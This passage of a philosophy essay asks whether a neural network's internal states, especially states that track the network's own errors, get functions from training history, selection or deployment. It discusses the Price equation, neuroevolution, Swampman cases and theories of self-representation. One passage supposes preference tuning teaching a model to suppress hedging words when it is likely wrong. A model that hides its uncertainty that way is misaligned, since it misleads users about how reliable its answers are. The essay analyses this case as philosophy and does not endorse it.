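The remaining difference is that mutations arise whether or not they would help, whereas a gradient step changes the weights in a direction that should help. This is a good reason not to call gradient descent selection, but a weaker reason to deny that it confers functions. A readout that training built this way can still be there because of what it does, have accidental side effects and fail to do its job, and Garson's parity argument relies on these considerations. Garson himself would not take the argument that far, because he also requires a population, to avoid assigning functions to rocks and stars. Shea's account excludes rocks and stars in another way, so the need to exclude them isn't a decisive reason to require a population.

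### The equations of evolving populations

Population genetics offers a more exact comparison. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, divides any change in the average value of a trait into two parts:

change in average *θ* = Cov(*w*, *θ*) + E(*w*·Δ*θ*)

Here *θ* is the trait and *w* is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The covariance measures how much items with more of the trait become more numerous. The second term is the average change in the trait within items, weighted by fitness.

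The equation also applies to the rocks. Suppose four rocks have hardnesses of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the sea destroys the two softest. The average hardness rises from 5 to 7. The relative fitnesses are 0, 0, 2 and 2, their covariance with hardness is 2, and the surviving rocks are as hard as before, so the equation gives a rise of 2. Yet neither Kingsbury nor Garson would count this as the kind of selection that confers functions.

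Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, explains that the Price equation always fits because it defines fitness by the change in frequency that actually occurred. The equation describes change without assuming anything about its causes, so it can't distinguish functions from accidental effects. If hearts that pumped more strongly also thumped more strongly, thumping would covary with fitness just as pumping did.

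The geneticist Russell Lande gave the effect of selection a form that looks more like gradient descent:

Δ*z̄* = *G* · ∇ ln *W̄*

The left side is the change in the average traits over one generation. *W̄* is the population's mean fitness, and ∇ ln *W̄* is the slope of its logarithm with respect to the average traits. *G* is a matrix of heritable variances and covariances, which measures how much the population varies in each direction.

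The monitor example shows how similar selection and gradient descent can be. Suppose a thousand copies with *v* = 0.5 have readouts with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01. Copies with a lower loss leave more offspring, and the log of mean fitness rises ten times as fast as the loss falls. The slope of the loss is −1.5, so the average readout rises by 0.01 × 10 × 1.5 = 0.15, to 0.65. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changed the readout by the same amount.

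But the 0.01 is an actual variance among a thousand networks, and those with weaker readouts left fewer offspring. A single network has a variance of zero, so Lande's equation gives no change. Gradient descent still changes the network, because the learning rate is a number an engineer chose, not a variance.

Frank treats both processes as special cases of one law:

Δ*θ* = **M**·**f** + **b** + *ξ*

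The force **f** is usually the slope of performance, and the metric **M** rescales the step in each direction. The bias **b** includes effects such as momentum, and *ξ* is noise. In natural selection, **M** is the population's matrix of variances and covariances. As the population shrinks toward a single point, **f** becomes an ordinary gradient, and **M** must come from something other than variation, such as a designer's choice. The law also covers Newton's method, which uses the curvature of a function to choose each step, and Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities using evidence. The law unifies these processes, but it applies both with and without competitors, so the fact that a process fits it is not evidence that competition took place.

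### Traits that spread in reinforcement learning

A population is easier to find in reinforcement learning, where the model's answers are actual variants and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and training compares each score with the group's average, so the success of each answer depends on how well the others do. If one of four answers to a maths problem is right, training makes answers like it more likely and answers like the other three less likely. If all four are right, training favours none of them.

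*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation to this process. One experiment used a policy with a finite set of actions, so that every term could be calculated exactly. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the experiment varied the correlation between that quality and a built-in trait. The reward function stayed the same throughout, but the trait spread when it correlated positively with reward and declined when it correlated negatively. The Price equation tracked these changes very closely. The paper also tests the equation on small language models.

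Philosophers of biology distinguish selection *of* a trait, which means that the trait spreads, from selection *for* a trait, which means that it spreads because of its own effects. Only selection for a trait can give it a function. The thump of the heart has no function because it spread by "hitchhiking" on the heart's pumping of blood. Similarly, a model's trait may become more common throughout training and still have no function, if it only accompanied whatever earned the reward.

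In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues also treat the spread of traits as selection. They ask which "training pressures" make some traits more common during reinforcement learning, and they call their framework Trait Selection Decomposition. The word "selection" seems justified here in the same sense as it may be for the pigeon, because the model tries different behaviours and those that do better become more frequent.

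This doesn't show that the weights undergo selection. Once the answers have scores, backpropagation still computes a separate correction for every weight, so training selects among answers but instructs the weights. Most language models also learn first by predicting text, when there are no rival answers to compare. The network gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the loss depends on the probability it gave to the one that came next.

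### Mutations that imitate a gradient

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) compares gradient descent with a process that has genuine variants. The process starts with one network and adds a small random number to each weight. It always keeps the mutated network if its loss is no higher than the original's. If the loss is higher by Δ*L*, it keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔ*L*) and otherwise goes back to the original, then repeats these steps. A larger β makes it less likely to keep a network with higher loss.

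They prove that as the mutations become very small, the weights follow the gradient of the loss plus random noise. Averaged over many independent runs from the same start, the noise cancels out:

average rate of change of *w* = −(βσ²/2) · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here σ² is the variance of the mutations. This is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If the procedure never accepts a higher loss, the average still follows the direction of the gradient, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

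The match also appears with mutations of finite size. Whitelam and colleagues trained a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine wave, and the average of 100 mutation runs was nearly identical to the result of gradient descent. If the mutations are too large, the two no longer match.

This procedure easily meets Garson's condition, because the original and the mutant compete for a single place. It arguably also meets Kingsbury's, because the mutant is a modified copy and the winner becomes the parent of the next mutant. So a process that is arguably selection follows the same course, on average, as one that appears not to be selection.

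Later work connects gradient descent more directly to biology. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) reports that Kucharavy and colleagues (2023) turned a population-genetics model of mutation into a class of evolutionary algorithms, and proved that these become equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in a limit. Grimmer objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from statistical physics, where β is inverse temperature, rather than from an account of how populations evolve.

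Grimmer's own derivation starts with a large population that reproduces asexually, and divides it into smaller lineages. An optimiser can then stand for the evolution of one lineage, as long as its steps include the right amount of random drift:

*W* = μ²*I* − (*V*′ − *V*)

Here *W* is the covariance of the drift, μ² is the variance that mutation adds in each direction, *I* is the identity matrix, and *V* and *V*′ are the lineage's covariance before and after one generation. This is the leading-order form of the rule. With this noise added, stochastic gradient descent and several more advanced methods faithfully simulate evolution. Grimmer concludes that following a gradient is part of evolution: "Fitness gradients are what selection implicitly and automatically computes."

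The result doesn't cover the way developers train most language models. Ordinary training does not add Grimmer's noise, and it usually uses AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. Grimmer shows that Adam fits the framework only after a change to its momentum term. Even where the derivation does apply, the computer tracks a lineage's average and spread without creating the individuals that are supposed to compete.

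### Why equal averages don't settle the history

On the etiological theory, a state's function depends on why the state is there, which an average over runs can't explain. In one experiment with noisier mutations, Whitelam and colleagues found that the average of 1,000 runs resembled gradient descent, but individual runs looked very little like it. In one such run, a readout may have survived because a particular mutant with a weaker readout lost. No such competition took place in the network trained by gradient descent, however close its weights are to the average.

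Even having the same weights as the trained monitor at every step would not be enough to give a network's readout a function. Suppose a program sets a network's weights from a table of random numbers, and by coincidence the table contains the trained monitor's exact weights at every step. The readout in this network has no effect on the next entry in the table, so its history gives it no function.

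The difference is in how the weights would have changed if the readout's effects had been different. If an engineer shuffles the monitor's signal, the readout fades under gradient descent. It would also weaken under mutation and testing, apart from random fluctuations, while the table would continue as before. The formal results show that, for small mutations, both training processes depend on the weights' effects through the same quantity, the slope of the loss.

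If this dependence is enough for a function, gradient descent confers functions whether or not it is a kind of selection. If Garson is right that functions also require competitors, we would have to identify them for each state. For a unit that tracks the network's own errors, we would have to show which other signals could have controlled the same output, and that training strengthened this unit's connections and so reduced the other signals' influence on that output.

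## Training history, design and use as rival sources of function

A neural network is also an artefact, and artefacts usually get their functions from people. A corkscrew is for opening bottles because someone made it or people use it for that. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) distinguishes accounts on which an artefact's function depends on its designers' intentions, its users' practices, its causal role in a larger system, or its history of selection and use. These accounts nearly always assign the same function to a corkscrew, but they can easily assign different functions to the parts inside a network, because engineers choose the data and the loss while gradient descent builds the parts.

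### The case for training

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training directly with natural selection. Weight configurations that reduce prediction error tend to persist, as traits that raise fitness do, so Goldstein and Levinstein take a configuration's function to be its role in reducing the loss. They admit that weight changes, unlike mutations, are not random, but they don't think teleosemantics requires randomness. In both cases, they argue, an optimisation process supplies a goal, and so a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. This argument is insufficient because the loss sets a standard for the network's output but does not determine which of the many things a hidden state correlates with it has the function of representing.

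Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give a more detailed argument in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask how activations in a language model could be about anything in the world when the model has only processed text. Their teleosemantic answer counts learning as a source of functions. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token (a word or word fragment), from the "ultimate" functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately.

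Their stronger argument concerns training that comes after the model has learned to predict text. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and mark the one with fewer falsehoods. Direct preference optimization then makes the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable. If some state tracks whether a city is a capital, it helps the model produce the preferred answers, so training favours the state because it tracks that fact. One weakness is that judges prefer what they *believe* to be true, so strictly speaking training favours states that track the judges' beliefs.

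Whether predicting text alone is enough is more controversial. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) grants that fine-tuning tends to select against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate, but finds nothing similar in pre-training. There, predicting the likely continuation of a text lowers the loss whether or not the continuation is true.

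Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that truth can matter indirectly. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that infers the situation behind a text needs fewer parameters than one that memorises wordings. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from its activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. They also raise the possibility that the activations record only the moves, and that the probe learned the rules and computed the board from those moves. To test this, researchers changed the activations to flip a piece from one player to the other, and the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

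This is good evidence that the trained model uses the information. Concluding that training built the connection *for this reason* takes a further inference, which is plausible because knowing the board is so useful for predicting legal moves. The activations encode pieces as "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player who moves next. Since the network predicts both players' moves, this encoding does not show that the activations are about the network.

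Cojocariu objected in 2026 that a language model's selection history gets its link to the world from people. For example, people saw pandas, wrote about them and judged the model's answers, while the model received only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend on people in this way, but they think the same is true of much human thought. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because other people's testimony connects their words to it.

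The objection is much weaker against self-directed states. In the two-weight monitor, the activation *a* was inside the network at every training step, and it caused both the monitor's activity and the target without any human testimony in between. The image classifier's error-tracking unit is a mixed case, because an error is a mismatch between the label the network scores highest, which is a fact about the network, and the correct label, which a person supplied.

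### Functions without goals

Butlin's analysis found that AlexNet met Dretske's conditions, although it pursues no goals. Butlin thinks goals require a history in which outputs affect later inputs and the learning process is sensitive to this. Reinforcement learning can provide such a history, but supervised learning cannot, because it gives the correct output for each input separately.

His main example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the score. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*, and it adjusts its estimate in proportion to the error

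*R* + γ·*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is the best action there, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose that DQN values a move at 4, and that the move earns no points but leads to a position where the best action is worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate rises. DQN comes to make the move because of what it leads to. AlexNet could not learn anything like this, since its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin puts language models that have only learned to predict text in the same group as AlexNet.

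A classifier's states can still have functions. A heart has a function without having goals, and the error-tracking unit could likewise have the function of carrying information about errors, even though the network isn't trying to do anything. Reinforcement learning may still offer more opportunities for states to acquire the function of representing the network itself. When a network plays a game, the expected reward from a move depends partly on how the network will play afterwards, so an accurate estimate of that reward carries information about the network's own future behaviour.

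The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked Dretske why the link between a state and a behaviour must come from learning, rather than from evolution or design. Butlin replies that thermostats and some plants would otherwise count as agents. This may be a good reason to require learning for agency, but it is not obviously a reason to require it for representation. The state inside a thermostat that switches on the heating is supposed to correspond to low temperature because an engineer designed it to.

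### Parts that engineers know nothing about

An engineer who designs a thermostat knows what its parts are for, but one who trains a classifier may not know that the error-tracking unit exists. As *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* summarises it, Hurshman's 2024 article *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* argues that the components of opaque networks lack functions derived from intentions, because engineers do not have the necessary beliefs about how those components work. The engineers can intend the classifier to label pictures without intending anything about the unit.

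*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, tries to base functions on intentions despite this. A system has the "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A component's function is then whatever it does that contributes to the system's function, even if no one knows about the component.

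The paper's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, but they wanted concrete that could withstand the sea, and the plates gave it that durability. On this account, the minerals had the function of forming plates. Similarly, a hidden unit could have the function of carrying information that helps a chatbot answer questions, even if the chatbot's makers have never looked inside it.

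The account differs from Cummins's systemic theory in holding that the whole system is *supposed* to do something. If the information a unit carries about errors helps the classifier do what users want, a false alarm is a failure by the users' standard. The account therefore allows for misrepresentation without appealing to training.

A unit's deployment function can also change while the network stays the same. In the two-label classifier, training built a connection that lowers confidence from 0.95 to 0.6 when the error unit is highly active. Suppose one wildlife survey records only the favoured label. Lowering the confidence to 0.6 does not change that label, so the unit contributes nothing to the survey and has no deployment function there. Another survey runs an identical copy of the network but sends every picture with a confidence below 0.7 to a person. There the unit contributes by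 carrying information about likely errors. On a training-based account, the unit has the same function in both surveys.

If use determines function, the same stone can be a doorstop in one house and a paperweight in another. That seems acceptable for tools, but it is harder to accept when a theory of consciousness relies on what a state represents. If a state is conscious only if it represents itself, and deployment determines what it represents, then whether the network is conscious could depend on what a customer does with its output.

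### Is training history irrelevant to interpretability?

The deployment paper's main objection to training-based accounts is that they don't suit the people who look for representations in networks. Interpretability researchers want to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build better models. These concerns are, in the paper's words, "largely ahistorical". They depend on how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from the role training gave it.

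The way researchers usually describe components gives some support to the view that a component's function doesn't depend on the network's origin. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a description of a component's functional role covers what causes it to activate, what happens after it activates, or preferably both. A researcher could give such a description without knowing the network's origin.

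Some interpretability research follows a network through training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. At first the network memorised its training examples, getting all of them right but doing badly on new ones. Later it developed a general method that mapped the numbers onto a circle, and then it lost the components that had memorised answers. An explanation of why those components disappeared has to refer to training.

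Training history can also help predict failures, which is one of the aims the paper lists. Suppose a unit lowered the loss in training because it tracked clutter in pictures, and the training pictures the classifier got wrong were the cluttered ones. A user who relies on the unit to flag errors should expect it to miss errors on uncluttered pictures of unusual animals. The user can predict this from the difference between what training kept the unit for and what people now use it for. Someone who had worked out the causal facts about the trained network could make the same prediction, so the example doesn't prove that functions must come from history, but it does show that calling history irrelevant goes too far.

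### Systems that maintain themselves

Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno proposed a version of the organisational account of functions in 2009. Roughly, a part has a function if it helps to maintain the organisation of a system that in turn maintains the part, and if the system has different parts that contribute in different ways. The account doesn't rely on past selection or on anyone's intentions. A heart qualifies because it circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, and the living body maintains the heart. A candle flame also maintains itself, since its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it lacks the necessary division into parts.

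A trained network does not seem to maintain itself in the way this account of function requires. Its weights stay the same on a disk whether its answers are good or bad, and people supply the electricity and replace broken machines. Training comes closer, because a useful readout lowers the error and gradient descent then keeps the readout in place. But the readout does not help maintain the optimiser or the computer, which would run just as well if the readout were useless.

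A larger system might meet the organisational account's conditions. If a company sells the network's answers and spends the income on keeping the network running, a unit that prevents errors helps to maintain the company that maintains it. This loop depends on customers who want accurate answers, so in practice the account would assign functions much as the deployment account does. Being part of a network is not enough to give the error-tracking unit a function, however useful its information is to the later layers. Defenders of the organisational account can accept this because they meant it for living things.

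### Duplicates without a history

Swampman is an old problem for theories that derive function from history. He is a perfect duplicate of a person, formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp, and he would behave like the original but have no past to give his states functions. Landau and Keren point out that language models did not evolve either, and they see Shea's looser conditions as a useful response.

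Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of Swampman, "Swamp LLM", is a model that has never processed any data but whose random initial weights happen to match a trained model's exactly. They conclude that its states represent nothing, because at the moment of its creation it has no causal connection to the world and no history of selection or learning to make some of its outputs correct and others incorrect. Butlin likewise accepts that a newly formed Swampman would not be an agent.

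One of these reasons doesn't apply to self-directed states. Suppose that a monitor's weights happen to start at *u* = *v* = 1, the values training would have given them. Then *m* depends on *a* from the first input on, so the random monitor is connected to what it would represent, because *a* is inside the same network. If *m* still doesn't represent *a*, the only reason is that it lacks a history. A self-directed duplicate is therefore a purer test of the historical requirement than Swamp LLM.

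On the deployment account, the random monitor has the same functions as the trained one once someone uses it for the same purpose. Many people will find this more natural than denying that it has those functions. Defenders of the historical account can reply that they are not trying to analyze what people would say about strange cases. Coelho Mollo and Millière also soften the historical view by adding that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the duplicate's states functions.

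Real duplicates are less of a problem. Companies run many copies of a trained network, and each copy has its weights because the original had them, so it can inherit the original's functions. A harder realistic case is Butlin's mimic, a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's actions. It might play an Atari game exactly as DQN does. Butlin denies that the mimic is an agent, because its training was never sensitive to the long-term effects of its actions. Its states can still have functions, but they are the functions of a system that learned to give the right output for each input.

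"Lucky Pre-Training" is a more precise test. One model learns to predict text and then undergoes preference tuning. The other only learns to predict text but, by chance, ends up with identical weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second model's states represent only what pre-training gave them the function of representing.

As a self-directed example, suppose preference tuning rewarded the first model for admitting ignorance, and so strengthened a connection from a state that tracks the model's likely errors to words such as "I'm not sure". The second model has the same connection by luck. When the state is active before a correct answer, the first model misrepresents itself, while the second only produces an unnecessary "I'm not sure". No experiment on the finished models could reveal this difference. Someone who wants representation to explain what a network does will find such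 a difference hard to accept. An etiological theorist will reply that it explains why the connection is there.

### Frozen weights and new uses

Developers usually stop training a network before they release it, so its weights no longer change in response to its successes and failures. If a disturbance lowers a deployed monitor's readout from 1 to 0.9, nothing raises it again. Does the readout still have its function?

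Butlin considers whether a system remains an agent after it stops learning. If agency were a capacity to learn, a game-playing system would stop being an agent when its engineers froze its weights. He prefers the view that an output is an action if it results from the right kind of learning, which can still be true of a frozen system's outputs. The same reasoning supports the view that functions acquired in training persist after it ends, since the readout still owes its strength to its past effects when the optimiser is switched off.

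Some etiological theorists require the selection history to be recent, so that organs which have lost their use also lose their functions. Mutations can slowly alter an organ that has lost its use, but nothing alters the weights of a frozen network, so training is still the most recent process that explains them, however long ago it ended. This requirement therefore seems to leave the network's functions in place, unless the theory also requires that something is still maintaining them.

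Freezing a model's weights prevents new functions from arising through training. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, uses a language model to break an instruction into simple steps that the robot can carry out. Its developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that giving the model a body added nothing to what its states represent. RT-2's developers, by contrast, trained their model further on robot control, which could favour states that carry information useful for handling objects. On the deployment account, however, SayCan's language model gains a function as soon as people use it to direct the robot.

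The error detector that Wu, Michel and Briot added to a trained classifier is a self-directed example. If the original training kept the activation patterns that the detector reads for some unrelated reason, their information about errors had no function in the original classifier. Once someone uses the classifier and the detector together to catch mistakes, the patterns acquire the deployment function of carrying that information. Training the detector shaped only the detector's own weights, so that history explains why the detector responds to the patterns but not why the patterns are there. A consumer-based theorist might think this history is enough to give the patterns a function, since the state in Dretske's rat also existed before it had a use.

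Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a frozen model might also optimise for a task while it reads a prompt. The model can pick up a task from several worked examples in the prompt, and they describe this as selecting activation patterns that suit the task. It is doubtful that this confers functions, because the weights stay the same and the worked examples remain in the prompt whatever the model's states do. The states' effects therefore don't cause those states to persist.

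### Fine-tuning that changes what a state is for

Fine-tuning can also give an existing state a new function. Suppose that, while a language model learns to predict text, some state *m* becomes active when the human author is likely to express doubt. The state helps the model predict phrases such as "it is unclear whether". It also happens to be active when the model itself is likely to get a fact wrong, because people express doubt about difficult questions and the model does badly on them. Developers then fine-tune the model to say when its own answer is likely to be wrong.

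The equation for the monitor's readout shows what happens in a simplified version. When the average gradient is zero, the readout settles at

*u* = E[*m*·*t*] / E[*m*²]

where *t* is the target. Let *m* have a mean of zero and E[*m*²] be 1. If E[*m*·*t*] is 0.5 when the target is the author's doubt, then *u* settles at 0.5. If it is 0.3 when the target is the model's own error, fine-tuning lowers *u* to 0.3. The readout becomes weaker, but it is now there because *m* correlates with a fact about the network.

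If both correlations are 0.5, the readout doesn't change, apart from fluctuations between examples. Fine-tuning leaves *u* the same, but *u* would have faded toward zero if *m* had not correlated with the model's errors, as it did in the shuffled monitor. So on an account of function that relies on stabilisation by feedback, fine-tuning can apparently give a state a self-directed function without changing its readout. Whether the state also keeps its old function depends on how much weight the theory gives to recent history.

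Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd for a relatively marginal procedure such as fine-tuning to determine whether a language model's states are about the world, when most of what makes these models impressive comes from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having meaning, since many simple organisms have states with meaning. The reply seems right, and it also applies to states about the network itself. A short period of training could add very little to a model's abilities and still determine whether one of its states has the function of tracking the model's errors.

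On the deployment account, *m* had the self-directed function before fine-tuning began if people already used the pre-trained model's expressions of doubt as a warning that it might be wrong. If nobody ever uses the warnings, fine-tuning creates the function only if the developers' purpose counts. It apparently does, because the definition covers what people design, deploy *or* use a system to do. A state could therefore have one function from its designers and another from its users.

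### A self-directed state that nobody knows about

If networks have self-directed states, designers and users have presumably not noticed most of them. On a training-based account, the classifier's error unit has a function even if nobody has noticed it and nobody told gradient descent to build it. It is enough that the unit's connections persisted because its activity correlated with the network's errors. On Hurshman's argument, the unit has no function derived from intentions, at least until someone discovers it. On the deployment account, the unit can have a function before anyone knows about it, just as the minerals in Roman concrete had a function long before anyone knew about them.

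The training and deployment accounts disagree most clearly when an unnoticed state works against what people want. If judges in preference tuning favour answers that sound certain, a state that tracks the model's own uncertainty could come to suppress words like "perhaps" just when the model is most likely to be wrong. The judges' preferences would strengthen this connection because the state tracks uncertainty, and uncertain answers are the ones in which such words would otherwise appear. On a training-based account, the state has the function of carrying information about the model.

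The people who use the model want reliable answers, and the state makes the answers less reliable, so their use gives it no deployment function. On the deployment account, the state therefore represents the model's uncertainty only if it serves some other purpose that people have for the system. Pleasing judges is a doubtful candidate, because the designers wanted that only as a means to getting good answers. An interpretability researcher who found the state would very likely say that the model represents its own uncertainty and hides it. The deployment account is supposed to fit the explanations such researchers give, but the training-based account fits this one better.

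## How a state could have the function of informing about its own network

A state that carries information about its own network may track another state of that network, as the two-weight monitor tracks the activation *a*, or a property of the whole network, as the classifier's error unit tracks the chance that the classifier is wrong. It may also carry information about itself. If training can give a state the function of tracking pandas, it can give a state the function of tracking another state or the whole network in much the same way. Self-representational theories of consciousness appear to need a state that represents itself, and it is much harder to see how a selection history could produce one.

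### Other states and the whole network

Much the same explanation applies when the target is another state of the same network. The monitor's readout grew because *m* correlated with *a*, and this can be true whether *a* is an activation or an animal. Training history has to help determine what *m* represents, because correlation alone does not. Sebastián and Artiga point out in *Information and Metacognition* that a brain state representing a moving red object correlates at least as well with the earlier brain state that detected the motion as it does with the object.

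The error unit is part of the network whose errors it tracks, but that doesn't mean the unit represents itself. Similarly, a scale built into a lorry includes its own weight when it weighs the lorry, but its reading is about the lorry as a whole rather than the scale.

When the network acts on the information, it can change what the unit's activity correlates with. In the earlier example, the unit's connection lowered the network's confidence without changing its favoured label. Suppose instead that there are two labels, and the favoured one is right on only 30% of the pictures that make the unit highly active. The network does better if it switches to the other label on those pictures, which makes it right on 70% of them. Once training has built a connection that does this, high activity goes with mostly correct answers, although training built the connection because high activity went with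 mostly wrong ones.

The unit therefore can't have the function of carrying the information that the network's *final* answer is probably wrong. The connection exists because the label favoured by the earlier layers was usually wrong on those pictures, which is still true after the switch. In this case, the best candidate for the unit's content is a fact about the layers before it, not the whole network.

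### Why the state itself is a difficult target

Every state correlates perfectly with itself, so it automatically meets the requirement of carrying information about itself. The psychologist Marius Usher's theory, which Sebastián and Artiga criticise, holds roughly that a state represents whatever it carries the most information about. If the state itself were among the candidates, the theory would imply that every state represents itself.

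Training cannot make anything of this correlation. Suppose engineers train the monitor's output *y* = *u*·*m* to match *m* instead of *a*. The expression for the average gradient on the readout then becomes

*u*·E[*m*²] − E[*m*·*m*] = (*u* − 1)·E[*m*²]

This is zero only at *u* = 1, so the readout goes to 1 whatever *m* carries information about, even in the shuffled monitor, where *m* comes from another example. Shuffling showed that the original readout depended on a correlation, but *m* cannot be shuffled relative to itself. The only state that might get the function of informing about *m* in this set-up is *y*, which is a different state from *m*.

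An etiological explanation needs a contrast between items that had some effect or correspondence and items that lacked it. Every past state matched itself, so matching itself can't explain why training kept some states' connections and not others'. Misrepresentation would also be impossible, because if an activity of 2 meant only that this very activity was 2, it would always be true.

A state could carry information about one of its own properties that it might have lacked, such as being distorted. Whether a theory of content can allow this depends partly on whether the theory requires a state to be caused by what it represents.

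### Buras's argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the basic idea behind such theories is that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. Todd Buras (2009), in *An Argument against Causal Theories of Mental Content*, argues that this can't be true of all mental states, because some are about themselves and nothing causes itself. A natural example of a state about itself is the thought that this very thought is about to end.

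The same conflict can lead to the opposite conclusion, that no brain state can represent itself. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel formulated an argument for this conclusion that has the causal requirement as a premise. Mikkel Gerken's *A puzzle about mental self-representation and causation* (2014) presents the conflict as three widely accepted claims that seem incompatible: some thoughts represent themselves, mental representation has to meet a causal condition, and nothing causes itself.

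Newman (2025), in *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation*, rejects the claim that nothing causes itself. In an example from physicists, a pool ball falls into a wormhole, travels back in time and knocks its earlier self into the wormhole. Each event in the loop helps cause itself through the others, and Newman argues that the loop as a whole causes itself directly. He hopes this will make room for conscious states that are aware of themselves, but grants that one may doubt whether brains contain causal loops. Artificial networks don't appear to contain such loops. Even in a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself, the activity at one step causes the activity at the next, never the reverse.

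An etiological theory can explain why a state has a function without appealing to self-causation. Earlier occurrences of *m* affected the loss, which shaped the readout that later occurrences of *m* pass through. A *type* of state can therefore help explain its own role in the network, even though no single occurrence causes itself. Buras's argument is a problem only if the theory also requires the target to cause the state.

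### Content without causation by the target

Consumer-based theories don't add this requirement. On Millikan's view, what a state represents depends on what must be true for its consumer to perform its function, which need not have caused the state. The error unit can represent the classifier's mistake only if the mistake need not cause the unit's activity. The unit becomes active before the classifier produces a label, so the mistake can't cause that activity. The mistake and the activity both result from the picture and the weights.

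This answers Buras, but it doesn't yet provide a case of strict self-representation, which requires the consumer's success to depend on a property that the state might have lacked. Suppose a unit measures how much of a picture is in shadow, on a scale from 0 to 10, but its activity can't rise above 6. Its readings are accurate below 6, but a reading of 6 may be far too low. Training could build a later layer that relies on this unit below 6 and switches to a second, rougher measure when it reaches 6. The switch helps because a reading of 6 is usually too low, so a consumer-based theorist could say that an activity of 6 represents its own inaccuracy. The activity would then misrepresent itself on the occasions when the true value is exactly 6.

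But the switch also helps because the amount of shadow in the picture is above 6. The two conditions hold for exactly the same pictures, so the training history doesn't favour the self-directed content. Consumer-based theories allow strict self-representation, but even a case designed to produce it can be interpreted as representation of the picture instead.

### A state with parts

In his own theory, Kriegel tries to avoid the problem by giving the state parts. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that there is something it is like *for the subject* to be in a conscious state, that this requires the subject to be aware of the state, and that awareness is a form of representation. Higher-order theories put this awareness in a separate mental state. In *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, Kriegel defends a family of theories in which the connection between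 the monitoring state and the monitored state is constitutive, meaning that one could not have existed without the other.

*Indirect representation and the self-representational theory of consciousness* describes a conscious state M as having two suitably integrated parts, M₁ and M₂, where M₁ represents M₂. Kriegel says that M thereby represents itself *indirectly*, much as someone sees an apple by directly seeing its front surface. Newman quotes him conceding that the state does not *actually* represent itself and that, at most, one part of it represents another.

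The monitor *m* can play the role of M₁, and its target *a* the role of M₂. But if *m* indirectly represents the pair because *a* belongs to it, then *m* would seem to represent the whole layer or the whole network too, since *a* also belongs to those. Kriegel needs a demanding notion of integration to prevent this. According to Closer to Truth, he suggests that integration is the relation that binds features into a single perceptual object.

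Training offers another kind of integration, which is joint use. Suppose *a* is the evidence that a picture shows a panda, *m* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how far to trust that evidence, and the output is their product, *y* = *a*·*m*. With *t* as the target, the training signals are

∂*L*/∂*a* = (*y* − *t*) · *m*

∂*L*/∂*m* = (*y* − *t*) · *a*

The training signal each part receives depends on the value of the other. If either *a* or *m* is zero on some picture, the other gets no signal from this output. Their training histories therefore can't be separated, and training is unlikely to produce anything closer to a single state with a single history. Even so, *a* carries information about pandas, *m* carries information about *a*, and neither carries information about the pair.

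Kriegel may be content with that, if consciousness requires only that an experience include an awareness of the experience. But this is still a case where one thing represents another inside a larger whole, which an etiological theory could already explain.

A part that represents another part can also misrepresent it. Josh Weisberg has argued that this exposes self-representational theories to the same difficulties as higher-order theories. Kidd (2009), in *Phenomenal consciousness with infallible self-representation*, replies with a version of the self-representational theory on which such errors are *contingently* impossible. A teleosemanticist could accept this, because a function that never fails in practice is still a function, provided that failure makes sense, as it does when the parts are distinct.

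### A state that lasts

A state that persists can carry information about its own earlier phases. Suppose a unit in a recurrent network adds 1 to its previous value at every step of a search, and training builds a connection that stops the search when the unit reaches 5. A value of 4 then carries the information that the unit was at 3 one step earlier. Even a causal theorist can accept this case, because the earlier value caused the later one. Noise can make the information false.

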